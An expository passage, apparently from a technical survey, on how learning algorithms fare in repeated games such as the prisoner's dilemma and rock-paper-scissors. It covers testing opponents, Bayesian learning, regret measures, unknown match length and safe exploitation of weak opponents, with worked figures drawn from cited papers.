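The formula shows when a test is a good bet, but the test is still risky. With nine rounds left after the test round, a player who tests loses 16 points against grim trigger, while one who never tests forgoes 20 against an opponent who always cooperates. Powers and Shoham concluded in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, as DiGiovanni and Tewari did, that no learner can guarantee a best response to both opponents.

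They suggested two ways around the problem. One is to exclude opponents like grim trigger, either by requiring some randomness, as DiGiovanni and Tewari do, or by allowing only opponents who react to the player's recent moves and not to their own. The other is to lower the target to the best average that a player can still reach after an arbitrary opening. A player who has provoked grim trigger and now earns 1 per round meets that target. The player has still lost points, but under this definition the loss is not a failure of learning.

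Identifying a strategy can also take a very long time. An opponent who reacts to the player's last ten moves may have a different reply to each of the 1,024 possible sequences. Powers and Shoham also describe an opponent who looks like a steady defector but has a small chance of starting to cooperate each time the player does, and then keeps cooperating as long as the player does. If that chance is 1 per cent, the player has to cooperate about 100 times on average before the opponent responds. With Axelrod's payoffs, the player loses 1 point on each attempt compared with defecting, then gains 2 points per round from mutual cooperation. The player breaks even after roughly 150 rounds in total, and can't count on having that many when the match length is hidden.

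Testing an opponent is more worthwhile when the player can use the result in later matches. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, point out that an agent often meets the same type of opponent in several separate matches, for example when an auctioneer sells one item after another to the same pool of bidders. Each match starts with a new history, but the agent keeps what it has learned. Suppose a player will face ten opponents in turn, all certain to follow the same rule, in matches that last ten rounds on average. Provoking grim trigger in the first match still loses the player 16 points, but discovering that the opponents always cooperate now gains 20 points in each of ten matches. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that they always cooperate is above about 7 per cent, down from 44 per cent for a single match.

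### A partner who forgives everything

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) showed in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that a learner can fail even with a partner who never holds a grudge.

The learner, Alice, plays an endless match with a partner, Bob. In the simplest version, each chooses one of several actions in every round, and Alice earns 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Bob must be "open-ended", which means that if Alice commits to one action for good, her long-run average payoff depends only on that action, not on earlier play. This condition excludes grim trigger.

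It does allow Bob to react slowly. In fictitious play, a learning rule, a player chooses the best response to the overall frequencies of the opponent's past moves. If Alice has played one action 1,000 times and then switches to another, a Bob who uses this rule won't follow her until she has played the new action about 1,000 times. The guarantees for earlier algorithms assumed that a test of roughly fixed length was long enough, but here the necessary length grows with the match.

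Loftin and Oliehoek proved that, for every learning algorithm, some open-ended partner holds Alice's average below what the best single action would have earned. They build this partner from Alice's own algorithm. Suppose there are ten actions:

- **If Alice eventually settles on one action,** Bob works out a round by which she will almost certainly have settled, and the action she is least likely to choose. He plays at random until that round. Afterwards he matches that one action whenever Alice has just played it, and otherwise continues at random. Alice averages at most about 0.2, though the neglected action would have earned her 1 per round in the long run.
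- **If Alice never stops switching,** Bob predicts how long she will stay with her current action and plays at random for longer than that before he starts to match it. Alice nearly always gives up too soon and averages about 0.1. Any action would have earned 1 per round in the long run if she had kept to it.

Some algorithms may do either, depending on chance. For these, the proof combines the two constructions and gives a shortfall of about 0.32 with ten actions.

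Alice's early mistakes don't lower her score here, because only her average over endless play counts. She fails because she never learns how long a test has to be. In a match of hidden length, play might also stop before Bob responds.

How worrying this is depends on whether anyone would behave like Bob. He needs complete knowledge of Alice's algorithm, and if he shares her payoffs, he also gives up most of his own payoff. Against algorithms that may either settle or keep switching, his strategy may be impossible for any computer program to carry out. The paper leaves open whether some program can learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

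Loftin and Oliehoek therefore propose assumptions about Bob's reasons for adapting. Under "computational rationality", Bob adopts a complicated strategy only if he expects it to earn more than any simpler one. He has no use for a trigger that punishes Alice for changing her action if he is sure she never will, but adapting to her makes sense if he is unsure which action she will play. Under a "cognitive hierarchy", the lowest level consists of fixed rules, the next level responds to those, and so on up to some limit. Alice then has to consider only strategies that respond to something she might plausibly do. The paper leaves algorithms that use these assumptions to future work.

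### Opponents who give themselves away

Some opponents are easy to identify because they react to everything the player does and never punish the player for it later. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, study such opponents in symmetric zero-sum games like rock-paper-scissors, where every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The player starts without knowing which action beats which, and after each round sees only what the opponent played, not who won. The opponent knows the rules but follows a fixed strategy.

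If the player knows the opponent's habit, it can predict the opponent's moves by elimination. It lists every combination of a possible game and a way of breaking ties, then predicts the move that most of the remaining combinations imply. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of them. With three actions, only two games fit the description, rock-paper-scissors and its reverse, and there are six orders for breaking ties. That gives twelve combinations, so the player makes at most three wrong predictions.

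Prediction isn't enough to win, because the player also has to find out what beats the predicted move. It does this by provoking the opponent. If the opponent always plays the best response to the player's last move, the player can try each action once and note the reply. The table gives the most rounds that the player can fail to win before it has learned enough:

| Opponent's habit | 3 actions | 10 actions |
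|---|---|---|
| Answers the player's last move | 4 | 11 |
| Answers the player's least-used move | 8 | 29 |
| Repeats a move after a win, changes it after a loss or tie | 13 | 181 |
| Answers the player's whole record | 14 | 29,525 |

From then on, the player wins every round against the first three, but it still makes occasional prediction mistakes against the last. This is worth losing a few rounds for if the match lasts, but a 29,525-round test is not worth starting in a match that might end soon.

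Harmless tests don't always show how to beat an opponent, either. An opponent who plays the same action in every round never reveals what beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always plays the worst response to the last move behaves exactly like one who plays the best response in the reversed game, and what wins against one loses to the other. Blum and Dutz show that a player who considers both possible can't guarantee an average payoff above zero, although it could beat either one if it knew which it faced. Their results also depend on opponents keeping to their habits while losing almost every round, which people might not do for long.

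### When the list of candidates is wrong

Bayes' rule never raises the probability of a strategy that the player has left off the list. Suppose the list contains only always cooperate and grim trigger, but the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. The player defects once as a test, sees the opponent defect in the next round, concludes that it faces grim trigger and defects from then on. Tit-for-tat copies each defection, so every later prediction comes true. The player never finds out that a single round of cooperation would have led the opponent to cooperate again.

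In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which players' beliefs become accurate, at least about what actually happens in the match. The condition is that each player's prior gives some probability, however small, to the other's true strategy. Later authors call this probability a grain of truth. If each player also plays a best response to its beliefs, then over an endless match with discounting, the players learn to predict each other's moves, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

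The theorem does not guarantee that players learn each other's full strategies or that they cooperate. Two players who cooperate in every round predict each other perfectly but never learn whether the other would have punished a defection. Two who defect in every round are also in equilibrium. The theorem also describes only what happens eventually, but at a continuation probability of 0.9, more than half of all matches end within seven rounds.

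It is also hard to explain why a player's prior should contain a grain of truth. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) notes that no prior can cover every opponent, because for any prediction method there is a strategy that does the opposite of whatever the method considers more likely. The player therefore needs a limited list of opponent strategies, and Nachbar showed that best responses tend to fall outside it.

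In matching pennies, each player might believe that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a coin each round. None of these three strategies is a best response to those beliefs, because a player does better by watching the other's first move and then always playing whatever beats it. Neither player has allowed for an opponent who does this. If both open with heads, the player who wants the coins to match stays with heads, and the other switches to tails for good. The matcher has now seen both heads and tails, so it rules out the two constant strategies and concludes that the opponent is tossing a coin. Every reply to a coin toss does equally well, so the matcher may keep showing heads and lose every round from then on.

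Longer lists don't solve the problem, because the best response to a richer set of opponents is also more complicated. Nachbar proved this for lists that treat both players and all actions alike, don't depend on the payoffs, and include simple variations on their members. The theorem covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are, and many other games if the players are impatient enough. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where one action is always better within a round.

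Later work found some ways around this problem. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy on the list, and shows that this is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed a very large list that contains every strategy a computer program can follow, as well as the list's own best responses. They use a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which lets strategies make consistent predictions about strategies that are predicting them. A program can approximate the result ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close it has come. The construction shows that consistent beliefs can exist, but it gives a player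 little practical help in the first ten rounds.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extended the convergence result to agents that don't calculate an exact best response. They draw one candidate strategy for the opponent at random, according to their current beliefs, and play the best response to it. Kang argues that this describes language models better than perfect optimisation does. The proof still requires a grain of truth and an endless match, and it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors.

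Testing an opponent by drawing candidates in this way can lose the agent a lot of payoff. Suppose the agent draws a new candidate every round, with a 40 per cent chance of always cooperate and a 60 per cent chance of grim trigger. It defects whenever it draws always cooperate, and the odds stay the same until it defects. By the end of round five, there is a 92 per cent chance that it has defected at least once, whether or not the expected length of the match made that a sensible bet. If the opponent was grim trigger, both players then defect for the rest of the match, which is also an equilibrium.

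## Measuring play against an opponent who reacts

Bayes' rule works only if the player's list of candidates includes the opponent's real strategy. Researchers judge algorithms that need no such list by regret, which is how much less the player earned than the best alternative would have, and look for ones that keep regret small against any opponent. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how researchers calculate what the alternative would have earned.

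### External regret

External regret, the standard measure, holds the opponent's moves fixed. If the player made the moves a₁, a₂, … and the opponent b₁, b₂, …, and u(a, b) is the player's payoff, the external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where both sums run over all T rounds. The first term is the total for the best single action against the moves the opponent actually made. An algorithm has no regret if R(T)/T falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponent does. Over a long match it then earns at least about the security value, because some single action always does that well against the opponent's record. Stricter versions such as swap regret, which asks whether the player should have replaced each action with another throughout, also hold the opponent's moves fixed.

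An algorithm needs some randomness to achieve this. Fictitious play is predictable, so in matching pennies an opponent who knows the rule can win every round. The player then loses 1 point per round, while always showing the better side would at least have broken even against the same moves. Li and Tewari (2017), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, proved that a small change is enough. In each round, the player tosses a coin for every earlier round and responds only to the opponent's moves in the rounds that came up heads. The player needs fresh tosses each round, because if the same tosses are reused, an opponent who reacts can make the player's regret grow in proportion to the length of the match.

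In the prisoner's dilemma, an algorithm with no external regret has to stop cooperating almost entirely. Defecting always earns 1 or 2 points more in that round, so each time the algorithm cooperates, it adds that much to its regret for not always defecting. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points a round, yet each has a regret of 2 points a round, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have kept cooperating.

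### Policy regret

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) described a flaw in this comparison: it changes the player's moves but keeps the opponent's responses to the original ones. An algorithm can therefore lower its regret by repeating an action that provokes the worst possible response, because this makes the alternatives look bad too. Constant defection does this against tit-for-tat.

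They proposed policy regret instead. It compares the player's total with what the best single action would have earned if the player had used it from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. The two measures rank three ways of playing ten rounds against tit-for-tat very differently:

| Play against tit-for-tat | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 | 20 | 0 |
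| Alternate, starting with a defection | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect throughout | 14 | 0 | 16 |

Low policy regret is still a modest goal, because it compares the player only with constant actions. A player who cooperates nine times and then defects scores 32, which is 2 more than the best constant action, and so has a policy regret of −2.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Any algorithm plays some action in round one with positive probability p. An opponent with unlimited memory can punish that opening for the rest of the match and reward every other opening, whatever the player does later. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected policy regret over T rounds is then about pT. The external regret is zero, because after round one all actions earn the same.

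The player can do better if the opponent reacts only to the player's last m moves. The player can then group the rounds into batches, repeat one action throughout each batch, and give the learning algorithm only the average payoff. Moves from earlier batches affect at most the first m rounds of a batch. Longer batches reduce their effect on the average but give the algorithm fewer payoffs to learn from. If the original algorithm's external regret grows as √T over T rounds, the best batch length grows as the cube root of T, and the policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). In a match of 1,000 rounds, that means batches of about ten rounds. The player doesn't need to know m, but the guarantee applies only when the batches are longer than m.

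Tit-for-tat meets this condition with m = 1. Grim trigger doesn't meet it for any m, because it also reacts to its own last move, so a single defection by the player affects it forever.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that, against some opponents, keeping either external regret or policy regret low makes the other grow linearly. Tit-for-tat is one such opponent. To keep external regret low, the player has to defect in nearly every round and so earns about 1 point a round, 2 less than constant cooperation would earn. To keep policy regret low, the player has to earn about 3 points a round, which requires cooperating in nearly every round, and each of those rounds adds 2 points of external regret.

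The conflict disappears when both players use "stable" algorithms with no external regret, because both then have low policy regret as well. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves hardly changes what it does next. One example is multiplicative weights, which gives each action a weight and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the more an action would have earned, the more its weight increases.

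In the prisoner's dilemma, both algorithms have low policy regret even though they end up defecting and earn only 1 point a round. Their regret is low because the comparison changes only a player's last few moves, and a stable opponent barely responds to those changes.

### Repeated policy regret

Liu and colleagues wanted a measure that covers opponents who respond to recent moves and alternatives that do so too. Their repeated policy regret compares whole strategies. Let σ be the sequence of strategies that the player uses over the match, one for each round, and τ the opponent's sequence. Each strategy states what to do after every possible history. If U(σ, τ) is the player's expected total, the regret is

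max U(σ′, τ) − U(σ, τ),

where σ′ ranges over the permitted alternatives. The opponent's strategies stay the same, but its moves change when the history does.

By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret. The best alternative for either is to defect in the last round, which gains 2 points with Axelrod's payoffs however long the match lasts. Over 1,000 rounds, that is 0.002 points a round. But low regret doesn't require cooperation. Two players who always defect have no repeated policy regret, because constant defection is the best response to itself.

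The measure needs limits on both the alternatives and the opponent. Liu and colleagues show that without any one of the following three, an opponent can make the regret of every algorithm grow linearly:

- **The alternative must not change too much from round to round.** Suppose the player has to guess which side of a coin the opponent will show. The opponent always shows the side that the player is less likely to guess, so the player is wrong at least half the time. An alternative that can change freely gets every guess right.
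- **The alternative must not remember everything.** A single unchanging strategy could use the length of the history as a clock and look up the right guess for each round.
- **The opponent must not remember everything.** In their example, an opponent settles into permanent cooperation or permanent defection depending on the player's first move. It knows the player's algorithm, so it can choose which opening to punish and make permanent defection at least as likely as cooperation. The player then averages at most 2.5 points a round, when the other opening would have secured at least 3. The opponent needs to remember only one round, because afterwards it just repeats its own last move.

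Their guarantees therefore assume that the opponent's memory fades quickly. If two histories agree in the last L rounds, the probability of any move may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. With two players, two of their three methods need γ to be at most 1/8, so no difference in history can change the probability of a move by more than a factor of 8/7. An opponent could cooperate 53 per cent of the time after a cooperation and 47 per cent after a defection, but could not react much more strongly. This rules out tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after a cooperation and never after a defection.

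With Axelrod's payoffs, the best response to such a weakly reacting opponent is to defect in every round. Cooperating loses at least 1 point now, and raising the chance that the opponent cooperates next time by 7 percentage points gains less than 0.3 points. The effects on later rounds are smaller still. These two guarantees therefore don't cover the kind of opponent that makes cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma.

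### Three algorithms

Minimising repeated policy regret is hard because each strategy affects the situations in which all later strategies are used. This makes the problem non-convex, so a search by small improvements can get stuck at a poor solution. Liu and colleagues deal with this in three ways.

One method divides the match into phases and starts afresh in each. It assumes an oracle, a subroutine that it calls in every round to find the strategy that would have done best so far in the phase, after adding some random noise. The regret grows roughly as T^0.8 if the oracle is accurate enough, but such an oracle may be impossible to run in a reasonable time.

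A less demanding method measures how much the player would have gained by changing its strategy in one round only. The sum of these gains over all rounds is called "local" regret, and the player can reduce it by ordinary gradient descent, a series of small steps in whichever direction improves the payoff. The bound on this regret grows steeply with the number of past rounds the player takes into account. In a game where each player has two actions, the bound contains a factor of 256 for three past rounds and about 4 million for ten.

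The remaining method works only if opponents change their strategies slowly. It treats the last few rounds as a situation and chooses how often each combination of situation and moves should occur in the long run. This makes the problem convex, but the chosen frequencies also imply a certain behaviour by the opponent, which the player can't control. The algorithm therefore makes a correction after each round if the implied behaviour differs from the opponent's real strategy.

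This last guarantee covers more interesting opponents, such as a version of tit-for-tat that makes occasional mistakes. It requires all players to make every move with at least some minimum probability in every situation. However, the proven rate of convergence is extremely slow. With one round of memory and a minimum probability of 5 per cent, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish how well it would do in a match of ordinary length.

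A more serious limitation for play against strangers is that the updates require the player to observe the opponent's strategy, including what it would have done after histories that never occurred. A player who has seen only mutual cooperation doesn't have that information. The impossibility results of Loftin and Oliehoek concern players who can't observe the opponent's strategy.

### From low regret to equilibrium

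If all players have low repeated policy regret over some number of rounds, their strategies for those rounds form an approximate subgame perfect equilibrium when the players repeat them endlessly. This means that after any history, no player could gain much on average by switching to a permitted alternative. In a match of fixed length, low regret gives only an approximate Nash equilibrium, but this still allows cooperation that an exact equilibrium rules out. For example, two tit-for-tat players who know their match will last 1,000 rounds are not in exact equilibrium, but neither can gain more than 0.002 points a round by changing strategy.

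The result for local regret would rule out gains from any alternative, however changeable, only if the players had low regret against all of them. Liu and colleagues leave to future work an algorithm that achieves this. They give a separate procedure for computing equilibria in which the players may coordinate through shared random signals. Its error shrinks as the number of rounds to the power −2/7, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many rounds.

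The experiments used the stag hunt, a game with two equilibria. If both players hunt stag, each gets 1, and if both hunt hare, each gets 0.5. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. In a single round, hunting stag is better only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In 10,000 runs of 100,000 steps, both players started with random strategies, remembered one, two or three rounds, and minimised local regret. They reached the better equilibrium more often with this measure.

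That is encouraging, but both players used the same algorithm with the same aim, which a player who meets a stranger can't count on. Also, neither player in the stag hunt has a reason to switch once both hunt stag, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each could still gain 2 points by defecting in the last round.

### When the algorithm doesn't know T

Many of these algorithms use the match length, T, to set their parameters before the match begins. The batch length for policy regret grows with the cube root of T. Liu and colleagues set the phase length of their oracle method to (T/P)^0.4, where P limits how much the alternative may change over the match. With P = 1, a phase lasts 100 rounds in a match of 100,000. Their other two methods use step sizes proportional to √(P/T).

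*Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) studies a player who moves first in each round against an opponent who sees the move and responds in a way the player has to learn, as when poachers respond to a patrol. The regret formula accounts for the opponent's response within the round, but not for how earlier rounds may have changed which opponent the player faces. The algorithm uses multiplicative weights. Its learning rate, which determines how strongly one round changes the weights, is √(8 ln N / T), where N is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds.

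To see what happens when T is wrong, take ordinary multiplicative weights with payoffs between 0 and 1. A standard bound on its external regret is

(ln N)/η + ηT/8,

where η is the learning rate. A low rate makes the first term large, because the player takes too long to favour the better action. A high rate makes the second term large, because the player overreacts to single rounds. The rate √(8 ln N / T) balances the two and gives a bound of √(T ln N / 2). If the true length is 100 times longer or shorter than the assumed one, the bound is about five times as large as it needed to be.

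The doubling trick removes the need to know T. The player runs the algorithm as if the match had one round, then restarts it with an assumed length of two rounds, then four, eight and so on until the match ends. Suppose the regret for a known length T is at most c√T, and the match ends during the phase with assumed length 2ⁿ. The bounds for all the phases add up to

c(1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2ⁿ)) < c√(2ⁿ) × √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.4 c√(2ⁿ).

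The earlier phases took 2ⁿ − 1 rounds, so the match has lasted at least 2ⁿ rounds, and the total regret is below about 3.4 c√T. Not knowing the length therefore multiplies the regret bound by no more than this factor, whenever the match ends. For a bound that grows as T^(2/3), the same sum gives a factor of about 2.7.

The alternative is a learning rate that shrinks as the match goes on. If the rate in round t is 2√(ln N / t), the corresponding bound for multiplicative weights is √(T ln N), only 1.4 times the bound for a known length. The table compares the bounds for two actions:

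| Learning rate | Match ends after 100 rounds | Match ends after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Set for 100 rounds | 5.9 | 297 |
| Set for 10,000 rounds | 29.7 | 58.9 |
| Doubling trick | 14.7 | 180 |
| Shrinking rate | 8.3 | 83 |

Sampled fictitious play needs neither a learning rate nor the match length T. Li and Tewari proved that its regret grows only slightly faster than √T, but their bound contains a large constant. With two actions, the bound is too loose to be useful for matches shorter than about 240,000 rounds.

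### Restarting against an opponent who remembers

The doubling trick adds up the regret of separate phases. This works for external regret because no single action can do better over the whole match than the best action in each phase. But the opponent doesn't restart when the player does. If the comparison includes the opponent's reactions, the opponent's behaviour in one phase may depend on anything the player did earlier. The rest of the argument is inferred from the results above and is not a theorem from any of these papers.

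Restarts should do little harm if the opponent reacts only to the player's last m moves. Each restart then adds at most m rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to earlier moves, and a match of 1,000 rounds has only ten phases. Fading memory also limits the effect of earlier moves, which is why the oracle method of Liu and colleagues can restart many times and keep its guarantee.

Each time an algorithm restarts against grim trigger, it risks ending cooperation permanently. If it has a 50 per cent chance of making a test defection at the start of each phase, it provokes grim trigger half the time when there is only one phase. With ten phases in 1,000 rounds, it does so 99.9 per cent of the time. The 3.4 in the formula does not include this risk.

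Restarts can also prevent the player from learning about a slow opponent. Suppose the opponent follows whichever action the player has used most often so far, and the player has used the same one for 511 rounds. The next phase lasts 512 rounds. Even if the player uses the other action throughout, the opponent won't follow before the phase ends. The algorithm records 512 failures and restarts just as the opponent is about to change.

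A shrinking learning rate avoids these restarts, but it also keeps the whole record, including rounds that are no longer very informative about the opponent. If one action earns 1 point more than the other in each of the first 5,000 rounds and the opponent's behaviour then reverses, multiplicative weights takes about another 5,000 rounds to favour the other action. A match of hidden length may end before then.

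## Exploiting a weak opponent in zero-sum games without risking a loss

A player who relies on the opponent's past moves can lose if the opponent changes strategy. In a zero-sum game, the player can avoid this risk by ignoring the past. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, a player who picks each move at random with probability one third earns 0 on average against any opponent, which is the security value. But this player also averages only 0 against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper would earn 1 point every round.

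Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is paper, which earns 0.25 per round on average. But always playing paper is predictable, and an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round until the player reacts.

In a single round, the player can only trade the risk of missing a gain against the risk of a loss. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates this trade-off for matching pennies. Suppose a player believes that the opponent will show heads, and chooses the winning reply to heads with probability (1 + λ)/2. At λ = 0 the player ignores the belief, and at λ = 1 the player trusts it completely. If the belief is right, the player earns λ on average, which is 1 − λ less than the best reply earns. If the opponent shows tails instead, the player earns −λ on average, which is 1 + λ less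 than the best reply earns. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and no strategy can reduce one without increasing the other.

Over many rounds, a player may be able to do better by risking only what the opponent has already given away.

### Gifts and the running account

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) introduced algorithms based on gifts from the opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) restates and extends these algorithms. An opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player's. The player could then earn more than the security value without risk by using that equilibrium strategy.

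The player keeps an account of its expected gains over the security value, starting at zero. After each round, it adds the expected payoff of its mixed strategy against the opponent's actual move and subtracts the security value. In the next round, it may use any strategy whose worst-case expected loss, relative to the security value, is no larger than the account. The account therefore never falls below zero, so the player's expected total payoff is never less than the security value times the number of rounds played.

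The account tracks expected payoffs rather than actual ones because a lucky win is not a gift. Suppose a player chooses at random, with equal probabilities, in the first round of rock-paper-scissors, then plays paper if it won and chooses at random again if it didn't. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing. The player averages 0 in the first round. In the second, it loses a point if it won the first, which happens a third of the time, and averages 0 otherwise, so its total is on average a third of a point below the security value.

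Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. The only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with equal probability, and every opponent strategy is a best response to it because all three moves do equally well against it. The account therefore stays at zero, and the player can never deviate from the equilibrium without risking a loss.

Now add a fourth move, "pass", which gives the other player half a point if that player chooses rock, paper or scissors. Passing is always a mistake, so the security value is still 0, but an opponent who passes gives half a point to a player who mixes equally. Suppose the player thinks that the opponent favours rock and wants to play paper more often. If it plays paper with probability q and mixes equally otherwise, its worst-case loss is q, which happens when the opponent plays scissors. Five rounds might go like this:

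| Round | Account before | Player's strategy | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Mix equally | Pass | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Half paper, half equal mix | Rock | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Mix equally | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Mix equally | Pass | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In round three, the opponent counters the player's move and the account drops to zero, so the player goes back to mixing equally. The player ends with an expected total of 0.5, whereas mixing equally throughout would have earned 1 from the two passes. The method guarantees only the security value, so the player can earn less than it would have by playing safe. If the opponent had kept playing rock from round three on, the account would have reached 4, compared with 0.5 for equal mixing.

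In poker, the player may see only one of the many decisions the opponent would have made with different cards. The version of the account for such games assumes the opponent would have made the unseen decisions as well as possible, so it counts only mistakes the player has seen.

### Which algorithms need to know the last round

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in when they use the account. One risks as much as the account allows in every round, as in the table. Another plays a full best response to its model of the opponent whenever the account can cover it, and an equilibrium strategy otherwise. In Jeary and Turrini's pseudocode for their versions of these two algorithms, the decision to take a risk doesn't depend on the number of rounds left.

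A third algorithm exploits the opponent only at the end of the match, once the account can cover the worst possible loss in every remaining round. The player therefore has to know how many rounds remain. In the game with passes, suppose the opponent gives away an average of 0.1 points per round and a full best response risks 1 point per round. In a match of 100 rounds, the player starts exploiting in round 92. If the player knows only that the match can't exceed 200 rounds, it has to wait until round 183 to be certain of staying safe. If the match ends after 100 rounds, the player never exploits the opponent.

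This loss may not matter much in practice. Jeary and Turrini tested their versions in Kuhn poker, a simple game with one card per player, using six cards instead of the usual three. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and the algorithms played in the first seat, which is at a disadvantage. The table shows the average payoff per hand when the algorithms started from a near-equilibrium strategy with a worst-case payoff of −0.061. The second opponent played randomly for 100 hands and then switched to a best response.

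| Algorithm | Needs the last round? | Against random play | Against the opponent who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium throughout | No | 0.141 | −0.041 |
| Exploits fully at the end | Yes | 0.172 | −0.042 |
| Exploits fully when the account allows | No | 0.202 | −0.040 |
| Risks up to the account every round | No | 0.270 | −0.035 |

The only algorithm that needs the last round did worse than the other two exploiting algorithms against both opponents.

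In large games, players usually have only an approximate equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini protect the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. This lower standard allows more exploitation because more of the player's winnings count as gifts. With a cruder starting strategy, whose worst case was −0.098, the algorithm that risks up to its account earned 0.481 per hand against random play, compared with 0.270 with the better starting strategy. Against the opponent who switched, it earned less (−0.047).

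### Accepting a small fixed loss

In plain rock-paper-scissors, a player who must never risk anything can't start exploiting a weak opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that exploitation becomes possible if the player may risk a small fixed amount. The paper's algorithm loses at most a constant amount in expectation, however long the match lasts, and its gains against a weak opponent whose strategy stays the same grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

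Each round gives the player a penalty from 0 to 1. In rock-paper-scissors, the penalty is 0 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a loss, so one unit of penalty is worth 2 points. The player sees only the penalty for the move it made, not the penalties the other moves would have brought.

The algorithm mixes a safe strategy with a learning algorithm. In every round, it gives the learner a weight of α and the safe strategy a weight of 1 − α. The starting weight is 1/R, where

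R = (1/δ) √(2T ln A).

Here A is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds, and the safe strategy plays every action with probability at least δ. R limits how far the learner can fall behind the best single action. The algorithm estimates the loss each action would have incurred. If the best action has beaten the safe strategy by more than 2R since the current phase began, the algorithm doubles α, restarts the learner and begins a new phase. Once α reaches 1, the player follows the learner completely.

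The doubling keeps the total loss small. During a phase, the learner falls at most R behind the safe strategy, and its weight is only α, so the player loses at most αR. When a phase ends, the best action is more than 2R ahead of the safe strategy and the learner is at most R behind the best action, so the learner is at least R ahead of the safe strategy and the player has gained at least αR.

| Phase | Weight on the learner | Most the player can lose in this phase | Least it has gained if the phase ends |
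|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/R | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/R | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/R | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8/R | 8 | 8 |

By the time the player risks losing 8 units in phase four, it has already gained at least 7. Its expected loss over the whole match is therefore never more than 1 unit, or 2 points in rock-paper-scissors. This limit holds against any opponent, but gains are guaranteed only against opponents whose play doesn't depend on what the player does. If a weak opponent notices the exploitation and starts to mix equally, the player gains nothing more.

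The safe strategy also has to use every action, so that the player can learn about all of them while playing safely. Every test of an action outside the safe strategy would add to the player's loss. Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Lattimore that no algorithm can keep its loss relative to a single fixed action constant while also learning to do nearly as well as the best alternative. If the safe strategy uses only some actions, their algorithm can still keep the loss constant by playing only those, but then it can exploit only the weaknesses that those actions take advantage of. Actions that the safe strategy rarely uses also slow the algorithm down, because R is inversely proportional to δ. They proved that no algorithm with a constant loss can avoid some slowdown of this kind.

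Even in rock-paper-scissors, where δ is one third, exploitation starts very slowly. Suppose the opponent always plays rock. Paper then beats the equal mix by 0.5 units per round, so each phase lasts about 4R rounds. With the settings from the proof, this gives:

| Match length | Length of one phase | Weight on the learner at the end | Share of the match at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 560 | 1.4% | None |
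| 10,000 | 1,780 | 7% | None |
| 100,000 | 5,600 | 100% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 17,800 | 100% | 77% |

A person would normally switch to paper long before an opponent had played rock 1,000 times in a row. The algorithm waits because the opponent could be setting a trap, and the algorithm has only 1 unit to lose.

### What a hidden length does to the guarantee

The algorithm uses T to calculate R and its learning rates, so a player who doesn't know the length has to restart it with the doubling trick. Each run can lose up to 1 unit. This is also true of the last run, even if it stops early, because the bound would cover an opponent who made every action cost the same from that point on. A match of T rounds contains at most 1 + log₂ T runs, so

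expected loss ≤ 1 + log₂ T.

The limit is therefore no longer constant, but it grows slowly with the number of rounds, from about 11 units for 1,000 rounds to about 21 for a million. In rock-paper-scissors, that is about 22 and 42 points.

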